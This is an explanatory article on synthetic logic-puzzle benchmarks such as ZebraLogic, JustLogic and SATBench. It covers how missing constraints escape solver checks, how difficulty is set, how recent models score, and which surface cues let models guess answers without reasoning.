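Sometimes the text has two reasonable readings. JustLogic uses "either ... or" for statements in which both parts may be true, but many people read it as "one or the other, but not both". Suppose the premises are "either it rains or it snows", "if it rains, the match is off" and "if it snows, the road is closed", and the conclusion is "either the match is off or the road is closed". The conclusion follows if "either ... or" allows both parts to be true, but not if it excludes both, because the road could be closed for another reason on a day when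 rain stops the match. A reader who assumes the second meaning would answer "uncertain" and be marked wrong. JustLogic's prompt does list the argument forms, though, which hints at the intended meaning.

People also fill in background rules without noticing, as with clue 4 of the house puzzle. *LLM+AL* (2025) uses variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed in 1998. The original has three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for two, and readers assume the boat is ready to use. In one variant, each bank has one oar. One person can cross with one oar, but two people need both, so somebody has to fetch the second oar before the usual plan can begin.

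Even the main rule is easy to get wrong. Someone might write it as "cannibals ≤ missionaries on each bank", which forbids a bank with two cannibals and no missionaries, even though that bank is safe because there is nobody to eat. With three missionaries and three cannibals, the numbers would then have to be equal on both banks, so every trip would have to carry one of each. Both would have to go back after the first trip, making the puzzle impossible.

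### Why a solver can't notice a missing constraint

An extra constraint is often detectable because it leaves the puzzle with no solution, as in this example. Removing a constraint never creates a contradiction, so when one is missing, the solver still finds an arrangement that satisfies the constraints it was given and correctly reports success.

A uniqueness test catches some omissions. Without clue 6, for instance, the formulas for the three-house puzzle have three solutions instead of one. In entailment questions, an omission may go undetected. If clue 1 is missing, the formulas no longer entail that Arnold lives in house 2, and the program stores "uncertain", which is a normal answer to such a question.

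Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, show how often this can happen when language models write the formulas. Three models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, read descriptions of 100 problems, such as scheduling and packing, and wrote programs to solve them. The researchers ran these programs on up to 4,577 instances and checked the solutions against reference versions of the problems. When the models used the constraint solver OR-Tools through Python and were not asked to speed up the search, 11% to 16% of the returned solutions were wrong.

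The researchers then examined the 12 problems with the most solutions that broke the reference constraints. These accounted for 750 wrong solutions, and all of them came from translating the description into code:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint left out | 38% | the program ignores one or two requirements in a long description |
| Output format misunderstood | 36% | the program marks "no kidney exchange" in a way that the checker rejects |
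| Familiar problem assumed | 16% | a shopper has to visit every city, although the description allows some to be skipped |
| Special value misread | 10% | a fuel cost of 0 means "no route" instead of "free" |

When a constraint was missing, the solver still reported an optimal solution, so the model got no error message to help it correct its program. The output format problems are less clearly the models' fault. All three models marked "no kidney exchange" in the same way, and Wang and colleagues say that the descriptions rarely specify such details. This suggests a mismatch between the question and the scorer.

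Benchmark designers face the same risk when they write formulas for existing puzzles or exam questions. Most generators instead turn formulas into text, but the solver still can't detect a constraint that is missing from the text. In ProverGen, for example, the prover checks the logic before the language model writes the sentences. People wrote FOLIO's questions and formulas by hand, yet Qi and colleagues report typos and reasoning errors in it too.

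### Safeguards

A good way to check the formulas is to have a second person or program write them again from the text alone. A solver can then compare the two versions by searching for an arrangement that satisfies one but not the other. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent. Otherwise, the arrangement it finds shows where they differ. For the house puzzle with and without the footnote to clue 4, the solver would return a grid with the cook in house 3, which reveals the missing condition. This check is stricter than SATBench's, which compares only the verdicts.

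The second version is useful only if its author doesn't repeat the mistakes in the first. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both assumed that the shopper had to visit every city. All three models also left out constraints in a problem called Coin Grid, and each had 25 wrong solutions. *HyperLogic* (2026), which combines translations by two models with human review, also warns that shared misreadings may remain.

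Benchmark designers can plant errors, for example by deleting a "not" or reversing an inequality, and measure how many their checks catch. *FOL-Proof* (2026) does this for automatic checks of translations from English into logic. Its test set has 2,000 sentence-formula pairs. Half of the formulas are correct, and each of the others contains one deliberate change in meaning.

Regression tests repeat cases that once failed, and developers run them whenever they change the code to stop old errors from returning. Every Reasoning Core generator also has basic automatic tests, which check that the stored answer gets full credit, that the scorer doesn't accept every unrelated answer, and that empty or malformed replies don't crash it. The test with unrelated answers would have caught the error in the Game of Life scorer. Sileo and colleagues stress that these tests do not show that a question means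 what it should or that its answer is unique. The futoshiki generator could pass them all if its scorer only compared replies with the stored grid. Sileo and colleagues also recommend giving a reply no credit if the program that checks it fails.

Some errors show up only when someone reads the finished questions. SynLogic's boolean_expressions task treats the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as true, and a logical test would not catch that mistake. Reviewers should probably solve each question before looking at the stored answer, because a plausible answer makes it easy to overlook a second interpretation of the question.

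Small random samples, like the 60 questions that Qi and colleagues read, can easily miss rare errors. A better check is to read a few questions for each template and special rule, along with the questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the stored one.

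## How is difficulty set, and how do current models score?

Developers choose how hard a generator's questions should be by setting the number of houses, clauses, proof steps or distractors. Each setting measures something different, and a question that is hard by one measure may be easy by another.

### Search space and solver conflicts

Lin and colleagues group ZebraLogic's puzzles by the number of possible arrangements, (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M attributes. The smallest puzzles, with two houses and two attributes, have (2!)² = 4 arrangements. The largest puzzles in ZebraExtreme, a newer set described below, have eight houses and ten attributes, giving (8!)¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ arrangements. Extra houses add many more arrangements than extra attributes. Two houses with six attributes allow 64 arrangements, while six houses with two attributes allow 518,400, although both puzzles have 12 cells.

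This count doesn't depend on the clues. The three-house puzzle has 216 arrangements whether the reader gets its six clues or every true clue, which would give the answer away. Lin and colleagues therefore also count conflicts, which occur when the solver Z3 tries a value, finds that its consequences contradict a constraint, and has to backtrack. They ran Z3 on every puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts.

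A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only a series of simple deductions. The three-house puzzle, as shown earlier, can be solved this way without guessing. The number of conflicts is a better guide to difficulty than the number of arrangements, but it measures difficulty for one solver with one encoding. A language model may well lose track in a long series of simple deductions that Z3 completes without a conflict.

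SATBench sets difficulty by the number of clauses. Easy puzzles have 4 to 19, medium puzzles 20 to 30 and hard puzzles 31 to 50. This is a weak measure for puzzles without a solution, because adding conditions never removes a contradiction. If the four clashing conditions about the musicians were part of a 40-condition puzzle, a reader who spotted them could ignore the other 36. Counting the fewest clues needed to refute a wrong answer, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

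### Proof steps, chains and distractors

Benchmarks that ask about entailment usually set difficulty by the number of steps in the proof. JustLogic's proof size counts all the arguments in a proof, including those that don't depend on each other. Suppose the program derives c from "b or c" and "not b". If it supports each of these premises with its own argument, the proof has size 3, but its longest chain has two steps. If it instead supports only "not b", and then supports a premise of that new argument, the size is still 3 but the longest chain has three steps.

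Chen and colleagues found that in 58.8% of JustLogic's questions, the longest chain is shorter than the proof size. The gap widens as proofs grow. At size 7, the longest chain averages 4.67 steps, and only 2.1% of the proofs are seven-step chains. A score at size 7 therefore shouldn't be read as a score on seven-step reasoning.

It isn't clear which of the two measures affects a model's accuracy more. Chen and colleagues made 78 comparisons that held one measure fixed and varied the other, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy. The type of argument has a clearer effect. Among proofs of the same size, accuracy averaged over models was 10.4 percentage points lower for those with a reductio ad absurdum, 8.0 points lower for those with a modus tollens, and 5.7 points higher for those with a modus ponens.

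Distractors make a question longer, but length alone seems to lower accuracy very little. Chen and colleagues added logically irrelevant premises to 350 questions and tested six models. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average, and no model lost more than 1.4 points.

Distractors may lower scores more than puzzle size does. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds five distractors, called red herrings, to zebra puzzles. GPT-4o mini solved only 36% of these puzzles when they had two houses and three attributes, which allow eight arrangements. It solved 58.8% of ZebraLogic's small puzzles, nearly all of which are at least that large. The comparison is rough because the two sets come from different generators.

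### The collapse of early 2025

ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles of each of 25 sizes. At the start of 2025, Lin and colleagues reported these scores:

| Model | All 1,000 puzzles | Small (under 10³ arrangements) | Medium (10³ to 10⁶) | Large (10⁶ to 10¹⁰) | X-large (10¹⁰ or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
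| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The top two are reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The score for o1 is the best of three runs, so it is slightly inflated.

Lin and colleagues called the decline the "curse of complexity". Making models bigger helped only on the easier puzzles. Llama 3.1 solved 1.5% of the large ones with either 70 billion or 405 billion parameters. Repeated attempts helped more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle and counted any correct reply as a solution, its score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%, though it was still only 7.0% on the X-large puzzles. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the right reply, but can take a majority vote, which scored 38.0% with 32 replies.

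The researchers concluded that the limitation persists with larger models and more computation, "suggesting inherent constraints" in the reasoning of current models. They were more hopeful about longer reasoning. The model o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens (word fragments) per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. It used roughly 400 tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its token count levelled off above 30 conflicts.

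### Did the limit hold?

Scores rose quickly after that. In mid-2025, Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, reported 95.0% for an updated Qwen3-235B-A22B, up from 37.7% for the earlier version with thinking mode off. Qwen's table also gives 89.0% for Kimi K2, and the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 89.3% for another Chinese model. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, ranks Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking first with 97.3%. These models are all from 2025, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models can do now.

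The overall scores imply that these models also solve most of the largest puzzles. A model that scores 95.0% misses 50 of the 1,000 puzzles. Even if all 50 were X-large, it would have solved 75% of the 200 puzzles in that group, compared with 42.5% for o1 and 1.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the same calculation, the model that scored 97.3% solved at least 86.5% of them. The collapse that Lin and colleagues measured was therefore a weakness of the models of the time, at least for puzzles of up to 10¹⁷ arrangements.

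Both versions of Qwen have the same number of parameters, so the improvement likely comes from better training and longer replies. The training could have included similar puzzles, which may account for part of the gain.

Larger puzzles are still harder. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested several reasoning models on 564 ZebraLogic puzzles and found that, as the puzzles grew, the models wrote more and got fewer right. The researchers kept only puzzles on which every model finished its reasoning, so cut-off replies can't explain the decline.

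Some other puzzles show a much steeper drop. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, which is now over a year old, with five puzzles of each type at each of four levels. These are five of the 21 types:

| Puzzle type | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Dominosa | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Pattern | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
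| Galaxies | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Solo | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |

Difficulty labels are not comparable across puzzle types, since GPT-5 solved every normal Dominosa puzzle but no normal Galaxies puzzle. On Solo, GPT-5 failed all the easy puzzles, with replies even shorter than on the trivial ones, but solved all the normal ones. A fault in the prompt, the answer format or the scorer would explain this better than a lack of reasoning ability. On Galaxies, GPT-5 wrote about 21,000 tokens per easy puzzle but only 5,400 per hard one, so it seems to have stopped early on the hard puzzles instead of running out of space.

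A sharp drop in accuracy on longer puzzles can come from small errors adding up rather than from a limit on the model's reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, it will solve about 90% of puzzles that take 100 steps, but only 37% of those that take 1,000. Reducing its error rate to one step in 10,000 would raise the 37% to about 90%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability, although this calculation is simplified because real models can notice and correct mistakes.

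Because zebra puzzles are NP-complete, a model with a fixed token limit can be expected to fail on large enough puzzles, as can a solver with a fixed time limit.

### Reasoning in text and calling a solver

The scores so far are for models that work through the puzzles in text. A model can also translate the clues into a solver's language and let the solver do the search, which tests a different skill. A puzzle with 10⁴⁶ arrangements may be easy to translate if it uses the same few types of clue as a small puzzle.

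In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches and built ZebraExtreme, which adds 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes. In their system, the model turns each clue into a function call, and a solver looks for solutions. The model then gets feedback that its constraints are too strict if the solver finds no solution, or too loose if it finds several, and revises its translation. This feedback relies on the generator's guarantee that each puzzle has exactly one solution, and real problems seldom come with that guarantee. It also misses any mistranslation that produces a single, incorrect solution.

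These are the results for four small models that anyone can download:

| Model | ZebraLogic, text only | ZebraLogic, with solver | ZebraExtreme, text only | ZebraExtreme, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.9% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.5% | 39.4% | 1.3% | 60.3% |
| Magistral Small | 57.2% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.9% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 84.8% |

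A fifth model, Devstral Small 2, reached 97.9% on ZebraLogic with the solver. The solver clearly helps, but the text-only scores are weak evidence of how well these models reason. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited replies on ZebraLogic to 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1-preview used on average. On ZebraExtreme the limit was 30,720, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0% because it reached that limit on every puzzle before giving an answer.

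The token limit affects the solver results too. With the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of ZebraLogic's X-large puzzles but 84.8% of the much larger ones in ZebraExtreme. The larger puzzles can hardly be easier, so the extra tokens almost certainly explain the higher score. The thinking version of Qwen3 did worse than the instruct version on ZebraLogic. The researchers suggest that long reasoning confused it, but the token limit seems a more likely explanation.

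Access to a solver doesn't guarantee a high score. Flamant and colleagues connected a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to Z3, and it solved 56% of the puzzles with three houses and six attributes. Each of these puzzles has 46,656 possible arrangements, a trivial number for Z3. The failures therefore probably came from what the model passed to the solver or how it used the output.

A solver can also be used only during training. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write each deduction both in English and as a formula. A solver then checked whether the formula followed from the clues and whether it added anything to the earlier deductions. The training rewarded new deductions and penalized contradictions. This raised ZebraLogic scores by up to 49.7 points over the untrained models, and by up to 15.4 points over the best training method that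 rewarded only final answers. These count as text-only results because the models take the test without the solver.

### JustLogic and SATBench

Chen and colleagues have tested newer models on JustLogic, where guessing would score 33.3%:

| Model or group | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 1,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 1,050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 350 |
| Human average | 73.0% | 42 |
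| o1 | 72.9% | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 1,050 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8% | 1,050 |

Part of every model's score could come from regularities in the text, which the next section covers.

The human average comes from 18 people recruited online, who answered seven questions each. With only 126 answers, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 80%. Four people got all seven right. On the 42 questions that people answered, only DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than they did by a statistically significant margin. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 reasons better than a careful person with enough time.

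GPT-5.5 also does much better on large proofs. At sizes 6 and 7 it scored 84%, compared with 40% for o1, which answered "uncertain" to nine out of ten of its questions at size 7.

SATBench results need more care, because a model can score 50% by always giving the same answer. Wei and colleagues reported these scores in 2025:

| Model | All puzzles | Hard, with a solution | Hard, without a solution |
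|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 89.4% | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 81.1% | 18.9% |

GPT-4o usually answered that a hard puzzle had a solution, whether or not it did, and averaged exactly 50% on hard puzzles. Wei and colleagues emphasise that even the strongest model, o4-mini, scored only 65.0% on hard puzzles without a solution. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.6% on the same puzzles but did worse on those with a solution. Averaged over both kinds, the two models scored almost the same, at 78.0% and 77.5%. The 65.0% therefore partly reflects o4-mini's tendency to answer that a puzzle has a solution.

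Correctly answering that a puzzle is satisfiable also doesn't prove that the model found a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer for 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted its reasoning for only 46.1%. The judge sometimes rejected sound reasoning, so the true figure may be higher. Requiring a complete assignment and checking it with a program would be more reliable.

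### When the puzzles become too easy

Once models score above 95%, a benchmark is no longer much use for comparing them. With 1,000 puzzles, chance can easily move a score of 95% by a percentage point, so a difference between 95.0% and 95.5% is too small to show which model is better. Any faulty questions also account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

Unlike a fixed exam, a generator can then make larger questions. Chen and colleagues extended JustLogic to proof sizes 8 to 11, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 65%, compared with 90% at sizes 1 to 3. Larger questions also take more tokens to answer, so researchers should raise the token limit as well, or report how many replies reached it. Otherwise they may mistake running out of tokens for poor reasoning, as the ZebraExtreme results show.

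Matching puzzle size to the model also helps. *MultiZebraLogic* recommends puzzles with two houses and three attributes for GPT-4o mini, and four houses and five attributes for o3-mini, because the models solved 36% and 42% of these, respectively. Scores in this range leave room to detect both gains and losses. To compare models of very different strength, researchers can test them all on a series of sizes and report the size at which each model's score falls below, say, 50%. Stronger models would then reach this threshold at larger sizes, so the benchmark would remain useful as models improve.

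## Which regularities in the generated text give the answer away?

A solver checks each question separately, but a model can exploit patterns across the whole set. Suppose a solver has confirmed the stored answers to 1,000 entailment questions, and all the statements whose answer is "true", and no others, begin with "It is a fact that". A model could then identify every "true" answer from the opening words without using the premises. Checking the questions one at a time would not reveal this pattern, because each question still has one correct answer.

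### What counts as an artefact

An *artefact* is a regularity that the generator produces and that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the term formally. A feature that each question has or lacks, such as a certain opening phrase, is an artefact if it correlates with the answer in the collected data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task. The feature can be *granular*, such as a single word, or *abstract*, such as a large overlap between the words of two sentences.

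*Judging by the Cover* (2026), a study of truthfulness benchmarks, cites a definition of an artefact as a feature that predicts the label but is irrelevant to the competence the test is meant to measure. This suits logic better than a definition that relies on an ideal sample, because it is hard to say what an ideal sample of logic questions would look like.

Artefacts can also occur without any English text. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about Petri nets, which are diagrams of a system in which tokens move from place to place. The researchers verify every instance with a solver or a counterexample. They also shuffle the numbers that label the parts of each net, because numbers assigned in the order a program created the parts could be a clue to the answer.

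### Counting rules instead of reasoning

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how much a model can gain from such cues. Its SimpleLogic questions include facts such as "Alice is smart" and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The model has to say whether these prove that a given adjective describes Alice. Each question uses 5 to 30 adjectives and needs at most six reasoning steps. The rules contain no "not", and the closed-world convention applies.

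The researchers first set the parameters of BERT, an early language model, by hand so that it solved every question correctly, which showed that the model was large enough for the task. They then trained BERT on 560,000 questions from each of two generators. "Rule-Priority" picks facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. "Label-Priority" first assigns true or false to each adjective and then picks facts and rules consistent with those values. Both can produce any SimpleLogic question, but with different frequencies.

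| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The laws of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them should do well on both. Training on a mixture of the two sets didn't solve the problem. When the researchers changed Label-Priority slightly so that its questions had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step questions fell to 55.2%.

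The number of rules is part of the explanation. When the rules don't use "not", adding a rule can create a proof but can't destroy one, so a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the Rule-Priority set, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of the questions with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model can therefore do well on questions with many rules by guessing "true".

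Zhang and colleagues call this a *statistical feature* and distinguish it from artefacts that arise when people collect or label data. It arises naturally whenever a program picks rules and a query at random, but their claim that it should appear in any dataset whose designers haven't deliberately removed it goes slightly too far. JustLogic's program, for example, finishes the premises before choosing the statement to ask about, so the number of premises shouldn't help predict the answer.

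Satisfiability questions have the opposite cue. An extra condition can remove solutions but never add one, so among random formulas with the same number of variables, longer formulas are more likely to have no solution unless the generator balances the answers at each length.

### What happened when one cue was gone

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the Rule-Priority set. For each number of rules up to 80, about half of the questions had the answer "true". These are the scores on six-step questions:

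| Trained on | Rule-Priority | Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained on the original set lost 7.2 points on the balanced questions. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the rule count can explain the drop. However, the model trained on balanced questions also did worse on them, by 2.6 points, so they are probably a little harder. The rule count may account for only four or five points of the first model's drop.

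Balancing also raised the score on Label-Priority questions by 10.8 points, which suggests the cue had kept the model from learning something more general. But the model still got almost a third of those questions wrong. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) and found a similar pattern. The score on six-step Label-Priority questions rose from 50.0% to 57.2%.

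### Why nobody can list all the cues

The number of facts is a cue for the same reason as the number of rules. Rule length is also a cue, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measure rule length with a "branching factor", the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective. In the Rule-Priority set, a higher branching factor makes "true" less likely.

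Cues become stronger in combination:

| Known about the question | Share with the answer "true" | Questions needed per question kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The last column shows how much extra generation balancing requires. If a share p of the questions has the answer "true", a balanced set can keep 2(1 − p) of the total, made up of all the "false" questions and an equal number of "true" ones. The program must therefore generate about 1/(2(1 − p)) questions for each one it keeps. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless such features, some too complex for a person to think of, and that removing them all would take too much computation.

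Later work supports the first part of this argument, because researchers keep finding new cues in the same generators. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured how strongly several features of Rule-Priority questions correlate with the answer, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.277 for the number of rules, but 0.431 for the number of times the queried adjective appears. This makes sense, because every rule that concludes with that adjective offers another way to prove it.

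They also found a cue in how earlier researchers had balanced the questions by difficulty. For a statement that can't be proved, SimpleLogic measures depth by searching backwards from the query. But forward deduction from the facts tends to run out of new conclusions early when the statement is unprovable. A question that allows a long series of forward deductions is therefore more likely to have the answer "true", even though the set looks balanced by the backward measure.

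### What gives away JustLogic's answers

JustLogic has more obvious cues, which Chen and colleagues analyse in an appendix. Consider the earlier proof that fertilizers contain phosphorus. The statement in the question could take one of these forms, the last of which is invented for illustration:

- True: "The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus holds true."
- False: "The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus does not reflect reality."
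- Uncertain: "Fertilizers help plants grow."

"True" and "false" questions are about the conclusion, whose words also appear in the premises, while "uncertain" questions are about a different sentence. The longest run of words shared by the statement and the premises averages 10.4 words for "true", 10.3 for "false" and 2.5 for "uncertain".

The wording of the statement is a separate cue. The program puts 94.2% of "true" statements and 99.1% of "false" ones into a template such as "The claim that ... holds true". It does this for only 37.9% of "uncertain" ones and usually copies the rest straight from the database. If the program had taken its "uncertain" statements from the premises, the overlap cue would have disappeared, but the wording cue would have remained.

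Negation helps separate "true" from "false". The program negates the conclusion with probability 0.3, so about 70% of "true" statements are not negated. "False" statements reverse the conclusion, so about 70% of them are negated. Guessing "false" for every negated statement should therefore be right about 70% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested several *shortcut baselines*, simple rules or classifiers that use only surface features, on the 1,050 test questions:

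| Shortcut baseline | Overall | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and negation, with the generator's symbols | 79.6% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Overlap and negation, text only | 71.8% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 85.3% |
| Templates in the statement, premises not read | 66.4% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 62.1% |
| Trained word classifier, statement only | 63.2% | 57.3% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Trained word classifier, premises and statement | 38.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
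| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The rule in the top row doesn't have to compare wordings, because the generator's symbols show which sentence each letter stands for. It scores higher than seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested, and higher than the human average of 73.0%.

The word classifier does much worse when its input also includes the premises. They contain many of the same template phrases as the statement, which probably obscure the ones in the statement itself. The classifier also can't easily learn the overlap rule, because it uses only which words occur, not whether the same sentence occurs in two places. A low score for one baseline therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is free of artefacts.

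Another test also failed to detect the patterns in the templates' wording. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the statements without the premises and asked it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 33.7%, almost exactly what guessing would give. This shows that knowing about fertilizers doesn't help, but it is weak evidence about the templates, because GPT-4 saw only a few examples and had no reason to look for such patterns.

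### When overlap is sound reasoning

Part of the overlap rule is logically sound. If the premises are consistent and never mention whether fertilizers help plants grow, they can't entail that fertilizers do or that they don't. "Uncertain" is then the right answer, and a careful reader would reach it the same way.

Nearly all of JustLogic's "uncertain" questions are of this easy kind. A harder one would ask about something that the premises mention but don't settle, such as whether Sawyer, the dancer in the earlier example, practises waltz. The reader would have to check that no combination of premises proves or refutes the claim. Because JustLogic has few such questions, a high score on its "uncertain" questions doesn't show that a model can do this.

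Fact-checking benchmarks have a similar problem with claims labelled "not enough information". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines how the evidence chosen for those claims can teach a model shortcuts. As the title suggests, having no relevant evidence is different from having relevant evidence that doesn't settle the claim.

### Scores where the shortcut fails

A shortcut baseline shows only how much a model could gain from an artefact. To estimate how much the models actually gained, Chen and colleagues re-scored them on the questions whose answer is "true" or "false" and, separately, on the questions that the overlap rule gets wrong.

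| Model or group | All questions | Where the rule is wrong | Change | True and false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% | −5.6 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% | −8.2 | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% | −14.6 | 74.2% |
| People | 73.0% | 77.8% | +4.8 | 67.9% |
| o1 | 72.9% | 68.4% | −4.4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 55.1% | −10.5 | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 49.1% | −15.5 | 47.6% |
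| o1-mini | 62.0% | 47.3% | −14.7 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 14B (R1 Distill) | 61.7% | 47.3% | −14.4 | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8% | 55.1% | −2.7 | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 43.5% | −8.4 | 29.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain the two best models, and GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grows from 24.2 to 34.1 points. Further down, DeepSeek-R1 drops below o1, and Llama 3 8B rises from ninth place to a tie for fifth, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable for telling strong models from weak ones, but not for comparing models with similar scores.

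Some of these changes could be chance. The rule is wrong on roughly a fifth of the test set, and o1 answered only 70 questions in total. People gave 126 answers, so their 77.8% probably rests on fewer than 30 of them. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that people weren't using the shortcut is plausible, but the gain of 4.8 points is too small to show it.

It is also hard to tell how much of each loss comes from the shortcut. Judging by the baseline's scores for each answer, about nine in ten of the questions the rule gets wrong have the answer "true" or "false". Llama 3 70B scores 96.2% on "uncertain" questions, but it answers "uncertain" to 56.3% of all questions, although that answer is correct for only 34.9%. Its score on "true" and "false" questions is about the same whether the rule works or not, so nearly all of its loss comes from leaving out the "uncertain" questions. A model that answered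 "uncertain" whenever it failed to find a proof would show the same loss without comparing words. Whether a model uses the shortcut or defaults to "uncertain", its overall score overstates how well it finds proofs.

A further test has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues gave each question the premises of a different one, and GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "uncertain" every time. But the overlap rule would do the same, because the statement no longer appears in the premises. The test shows that GPT-4o-mini didn't get its answers from the wording of the statement alone, but it can't show that the model was reasoning.

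### Clues from a unique solution

The guarantees a solver provides can also create regularities in the text. In a grid puzzle with a unique solution, the clues omit at most one value of each attribute. If they mentioned neither tea nor milk, for example, swapping the two drinks in the solution would give another grid that satisfied every clue. The clues in the three-house puzzle from Lin and colleagues omit Peter, tea and gardening, one value for each of the three attributes.

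A reader who knows that the puzzle has only one solution can skip part of the reasoning. Photography appears only in clue 3, which rules out house 1 for the photographer, and gardening appears in no clue. If the cook lived in house 1, the photographer and the gardener would be in houses 2 and 3, and they could swap places without breaking a clue. The puzzle would then have two solutions, so the cook can't live in house 1. Clue 4 puts someone to the right of the cook, so the cook is in house 2 and the milk is in house 3. This avoids using clue 6, which the usual proof needs to rule out milk in house 2.

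Sudoku players use the same trick. Suppose four empty cells lie in two rows, two columns and two blocks, and three of them can contain only 6 or 7. If the fourth also contained a 6 or a 7, swapping the two digits in all four cells would give a second solution, so the fourth cell must contain a different digit. *Unicity Concepts for Sudoku* (2014) proves a general version for larger groups of cells. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (2012) uses a related idea, the *unavoidable set*. If none of the clues lies in such a set, the puzzle has more than one solution. The paper's program finds about 360 of these sets in a typical grid, and the clues must include a cell from each.

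Even the layout of the clues can reveal something about the answer. Mašulović (2022), in *Deducibility in Sudoku*, proves that if the starting digits are symmetric and the puzzle has a unique solution, the solution has the same symmetry. This is because applying the symmetry to the solution gives a solution to the same puzzle, which must be the same grid because the solution is unique.

Players disagree about whether such arguments are fair. Mašulović describes a "Uniqueness Controversy" between those who use them to save time and those who object unless the puzzle's maker has promised a unique solution. He sides with the first group because uniqueness is an axiom in his logical system. But the axiom is true of any completed grid, because each cell contains one digit, and it doesn't show that a particular set of clues has only one solution.

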